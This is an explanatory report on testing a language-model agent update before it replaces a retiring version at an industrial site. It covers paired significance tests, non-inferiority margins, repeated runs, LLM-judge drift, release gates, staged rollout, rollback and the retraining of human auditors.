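Even a small prompt edit can lower a model's performance. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed weeks of internal tests before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change to the model version, prompt template or search ranking, or after a major update to the documents the system searches.

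If only the drawing search has changed, engineers can check it directly by requesting 300 drawings and confirming the revision numbers. They still need to test the whole agent, because a search that returns the right drawing in a new layout could cause the model to make errors.

Serving faults can affect a small share of requests. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, as happened at first in Anthropic's 2025 incident, a single check of 200 orders has a 20% chance of never reaching one. A week of daily checks would send about 11 requests there, which helps if the fault leaves visible signs such as stray characters. The site also needs to know how much verdicts vary when nothing has changed, which it can measure by running B twice on the same orders. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors can change a model's answers even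 with randomness set to zero.

A memory reset removes what the agent had learned about particular equipment, so errors should increase mainly on tasks involving that equipment. If the site restores a dated copy of the agent's notes that it has already tested with the same model version, the earlier test result applies again, and running only the severe-error set is enough.

The main reason to run a full test after an update within a family is that nobody can predict which cases will start to fail. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked across tasks and updates. They did not study moves between families, so the last row of the table is a judgement. It is stricter because engineers have usually fitted the prompt to the old family's behaviour, and because the site's experience of earlier updates is less relevant to another developer's model.

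### Comparing verdicts order by order

Suppose B misses 1.0% of omissions and D misses 0.8%, in this pattern:

| | D catches the omission | D misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **B catches the omission** | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| **B misses it** | 0.7% | 0.3% |

In 1947 the statistician McNemar showed that only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong matter for deciding which is better. If the two versions are equally good, each of these cases is as likely to be a loss for the new version as a gain. The p-value is the chance that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed losses and gains.

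The earlier test of versions A and B on 1,000 orders found 18 gains and 8 losses. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.076, so even halving the number of misses was not quite statistically significant. McNemar's original approximation squares the difference between gains and losses and divides by the number of flips, which gives 100/26, or 3.85, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With so few flips, the exact calculation is safer.

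Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided test that checks only for deterioration. In a compressed copy of Llama 3.1, they found a drop of 0.79% across several benchmarks, which would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.00002). Treating the original and compressed models' scores as independent would have made the drop harder to detect, because it overstates the uncertainty. When two models score about 50% and their results differ on 10% of questions, it does so by a factor of about 2.2.

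Their formula for the power of the test, the chance of detecting a real difference, also gives the number of cases needed:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × f / d²

Here f is the share of cases that flip and d is the difference between the error rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The flips are 0.5% + 0.7%, or 1.2%, and the difference is 0.2%, so

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.012 / 0.002² ≈ 23,500

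Waiting for that many real defective orders would take more than six years. If each version read different orders, the site would need about 35,000 per version. Testing both versions on the same orders saves less here than on a benchmark where models score 50%, because B and D share only a minority of their misses.

Only about 280 of the 23,500 orders would flip. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. If all the flips came from the hardest tenth of the site's orders, testing 2,350 of those would give the same power as testing the original 23,500. But a test of only hard orders doesn't measure the overall miss rate, and it can't detect whether D has started to fail on easy ones.

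### How much worse is acceptable

Because B will soon be unavailable, the site can switch to D without proof that it is better, but it needs evidence that D isn't much worse. A test that finds no significant difference is poor evidence of that. If D missed 1.5% of omissions, as C did, a test of 1,000 orders would have at most about a one in four chance of detecting the rise.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the site chooses a margin, which is the largest rise in the miss rate it would accept. It accepts D only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is below that margin. In the formula, d becomes the difference between the true change in the miss rate and the margin. The table gives the number of orders needed for an 80% chance of accepting D if 1.2% of verdicts flip.

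| Margin, percentage points | Extra misses a year at the margin | Orders needed if D equals B | Orders needed if D is 0.2 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 94,000 | 10,500 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 10,500 | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 3,800 | 1,900 |

The full paired test uses a margin of 0.3 points, and the short test uses 0.5. A site that can't accept 11 more misses a year must run a larger test or add another safeguard. It should also measure each new version against the same baseline, so that small losses don't build up across versions as the nuclear rule allows.

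A dangerous change may barely affect the average. Suppose 1 in 20 defective orders involves high-voltage equipment, and the miss rate on those orders rises from 0.1% to 4%. The overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin, even though the agent is now forty times as likely to miss a potentially fatal omission. A separate set of 75 high-voltage orders would reveal the change 95% of the time. The severe-error set has 300 orders, and a result with no misses rules out a miss rate above 1%.

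### Repeated runs

Because a model's answers vary, one reading of each order can show a change that isn't real or hide one that is. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where researchers ask whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's own error. The reliable change index for one question is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

where p is the share of repeated runs that the model gets right and S is the typical error in the difference between two such shares. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

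Cacioli asked four small models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. But accuracy changed reliably on 21% of questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, rising on some and falling on others. (The Llama figure would be 30% based on the paper's count of changed questions within a subset.) Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, although each improved in the other three subjects.

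For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the index with a single run of each version with randomness set to zero. The single runs showed no change on 42% of the questions that had changed reliably, and 25% of the flips they showed were not reliable changes.

The index behind these percentages can count noise as real change, because Cacioli uses one value of S for all questions in a pair. Most questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, which makes S small, so a shift of two runs in ten counts as reliable. But if an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about 50% of the time. Cacioli acknowledges that the single value is a simplification, and reports that using separate values for easy and hard questions made even more changes count as reliable. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels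 as a check, the number of deteriorations for Qwen was no higher than chance could produce.

The site can still use the index to choose orders for engineers to review. Cacioli calculates that three runs are enough to measure differences between questions with a reliability of 0.90, but they are a weak test of any one order. An agent that misses a particular omission 10% of the time will catch it in all three runs 73% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the site needs 29 runs.

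For estimating the overall miss rate, new orders are more useful than repeated readings of old ones. Repeats help when the site has no new orders left. Engineers should then average the runs for each order before comparing versions, because ten readings of one order are not ten independent cases.

### Automatic graders can change the result

Planted omissions have known answers, so a simple program can grade the verdicts. Many companies don't have known answers and use another language model as a judge. Even if the same judge grades both versions, its errors may not cancel out in the comparison.

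*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether a judge's error rates change when the coding agent it grades is updated. Three judges each assessed 20 pairs of agent versions, and software tests established which fixes really worked. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions in a way that affected the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the software tests could not confirm. The judges also accepted failed fixes more often when a more capable agent had written them.

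Measuring the judge's error rates on the old version and correcting for them raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides by the difference between the share of good answers the judge accepts and the share of bad answers it accepts. If a judge accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, the divisor is 0.6, so a 3-point shift in the judge's behaviour becomes an error of 5 points.

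Li therefore recommends checking a sample of current answers from both versions against a trusted standard. Using the judge as well does little to reduce the amount of checking needed. With 80 tasks checked this way, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

### Release gates

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that blocks a new version that fails a specified test. Chishti and colleagues propose that each customer writes down how the model must behave, groups the tests by type of risk, and sets a threshold for each group. In their example, an assistant that writes database code must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex code, format every structured answer correctly and commit no security violations. An update that fails any group goes to a person for review, even if its average score has risen.

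One study tested this by running 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Database and login functions were mostly stable across models, but structured output was not. An average score could have hidden two problems: Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a receiving program might not expect.

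The trial is too small to support the thresholds. With about eight prompts in each group and five runs per prompt, even a perfect result rules out only failure rates above 7%, and only if the runs are independent. Chishti and colleagues also ran the trial by hand on Claude's website, which does not show exact version identifiers. They say they chose their thresholds by intuition, don't know how many runs are enough, and can't tell how much of the assistant's real work the prompts cover.

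Perfect scores make awkward thresholds. If D formats 99.5% of its answers correctly, 200 answers will still include at least one error 63% of the time. If it misses 0.1% of severe omissions, it will miss at least one of 300 in 26% of tests. The gates for D could allow for this:

| Gate | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|
| Format | The software sends every unreadable answer, refusal and timeout to a person |
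| Severe errors | No misses in 300 orders, or engineers correct the cause of each miss and a fresh set of 300 is clean |
| Other misses | The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the miss rate is below 0.3 points |
| Unnecessary returns | D returns no more than 3% of complete orders |

### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

A shadow run exposes D to current orders, live drawings and the site's real time limits. Staff only have to read the orders on which B and D disagree, because McNemar's test uses only those. If each version wrongly returns 2% of complete orders, staff would read at most about 20 orders a day instead of 500. Two weeks would include nearly 7,000 complete orders, enough to measure unnecessary returns well, but only about 140 defective ones. Engineers must stop D from sending messages or writing to B's memory store during the run.

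The site can then give D a growing share of the real work. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast it can do so. Their assessor starts with some confidence, P, that the system is free of faults that could cause a mishap, and makes no other assumption about its failure rate. They then work out how much more the system can operate, after a period without mishaps, before the worst-case risk of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They call this further operation the confidence horizon and express it as a multiple, k, of the past operation. The table shows the value of P that each multiple requires.

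| k | P for a 90% chance of no mishap | P for a 95% chance | P for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

An assessor with 80% initial confidence who accepts a 10% risk can plan for three times as much operation as the system has already had. In one example, a company runs one driverless car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. Those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars.

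No one can be 80% confident that a language model is faultless. Bishop and colleagues allow the same calculation for a short period if the failure rate is probably so low that it hardly adds to the risk. That can't apply to ordinary misses, which happen every ten days or so, but it could apply to missed high-voltage isolations. If the site is 80% confident that D almost never misses those, it could release D in three stages:

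| Stage | D's share of orders | Days | Orders read by the end | Further orders supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 350 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 30% | 7 | 1,400 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 100% | 8 | 5,400 | 16,200 |

Going straight from the first stage to full use would use up the horizon in two days. B should also read D's orders during the first week, because there is no earlier operation to rely on. The final claim is still modest, because 16,200 orders would include only about 16 high-voltage omissions.

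Under this method, a single failure removes all the confidence built up before it. The method also assumes that the system and the work it does stay the same.

The site should decide in advance when to go back to B. For example, it could switch back after any missed high-voltage isolation, or after eight misses in a month of audited orders. If 300 orders in the month are defective, a version that misses 1% of them has about a 1% chance of reaching eight misses, while one that misses 5% has a 98% chance. At 2% the chance is only about one in four, so the rule can't replace the paired test. Engineers also need to keep B's prompt, settings and memory store, and practise the switch before they need it.

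### Retesting the people who supervise the model

An update can make supervisors' knowledge of the old version less useful, as in the earlier example of the technicians and the scanned drawings. Suppose auditors re-read some orders and catch 60% of the omissions that B misses but only 30% of those that D misses at first. Among the defective orders they re-read, 40% more omissions then get through with D (0.8% × 0.7 = 0.56%) than with B (1.0% × 0.4 = 0.40%), although D is the better model.

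Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed this effect with a game in which people judged whether factory products were defective, with an AI system's advice. Players learned when to overrule the system, so an update that made it more accurate but moved its errors to other products could lower the team's performance. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which is one minus the negative flip rate. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

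People also find it hard to judge whether an update has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose one. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. When an update did make the agent worse overall, participants chose the better agent 42.0% of the time if they watched the two on the grid they had just corrected, and 72.7% of the time if they watched them on the grid where the agents' scores differed most.

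Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking auditors whether they feel well informed about D would not reveal a problem. The participants were online volunteers playing a simple game. Experienced auditors might do better, but they might also be more attached to what they know about B. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people who see an AI system do well can carry higher expectations into later tasks, even very different ones.

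Tests of new model versions often leave out the people who supervise the model. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that tested two versions of a breast-screening product using a quality scheme for human readers. The study compared the software with the readers but did not assess how the software influenced them. The paper also warns of a "laboratory effect", in which readers recall more patients because the test contains unusually many cancers.

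The site could therefore brief its auditors with the orders on which B and D differ most, including some where D is wrong. It could then mix orders with planted omissions that D has missed into the auditors' normal work at a realistic rate and count how many they catch. About 40 of these orders for each version would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30%. Until the auditors have adjusted to the new version, they could re-read a larger sample.

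### Cost, leaked tests and retirement

Testing every change like this costs money and delays improvements. If one reading costs 20 cents, the full paired test costs $4,200, and preparing and checking the planted omissions probably costs more.

A sequential test can safely shorten a retest. It checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear, using limits that allow for the repeated checks. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant would produce many false alarms. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies sequential testing to repeated runs of agents. A version that misses 10% of severe omissions will fail on about the tenth order, so the site can skip the other 290.

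The site could also concentrate testing on the orders that a change is most likely to affect. *CASPER* (2026) ranks slices, which are groups of similar cases that a model should handle uniformly well or badly, and tests the most relevant ones first. For example, a slice might be all orders that depend on scanned drawings. This approach suits a change such as a new drawing search, but is less suited to a new model, which could fail on any kind of order.

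Retesting on a small subset of a benchmark requires more caution. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's overall score from part of a benchmark and its past results, but does not test whether this method detects deterioration or supports release decisions. An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is good enough for ranking agents, yet it would miss a rise in the error rate from 1.0% to 1.5%.

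Test orders can also leak into a later model's training data, and that model may then do better on them without having become a better checker. The site's engineers can cause the same problem by adjusting the prompt until the model passes the test. The remedy is to plant omissions in recent orders for each update. The test is still paired as long as both versions are run on the same orders. Recent orders also cover equipment that has changed since last year.

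A paired test needs the old version's verdicts, which the site can no longer collect once the provider retires that version. While B is still available, the site should run it on thousands of spare orders and store the results so that engineers can compare later versions with it. A two-week shadow run and a 22-day staged release take up 36 of the 60 days' notice that some providers give. If the site starts when D comes out instead of waiting for the provider to announce B's retirement, it has time to repeat a failed test.

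If D fails a gate only days before B becomes unavailable, the site has to limit what D does. If D fails only on high-voltage equipment, which accounts for 5% of orders, people can read those 25 orders a day while D handles the rest. If D fails the overall test, the site needs human checkers or an already tested model from another family.
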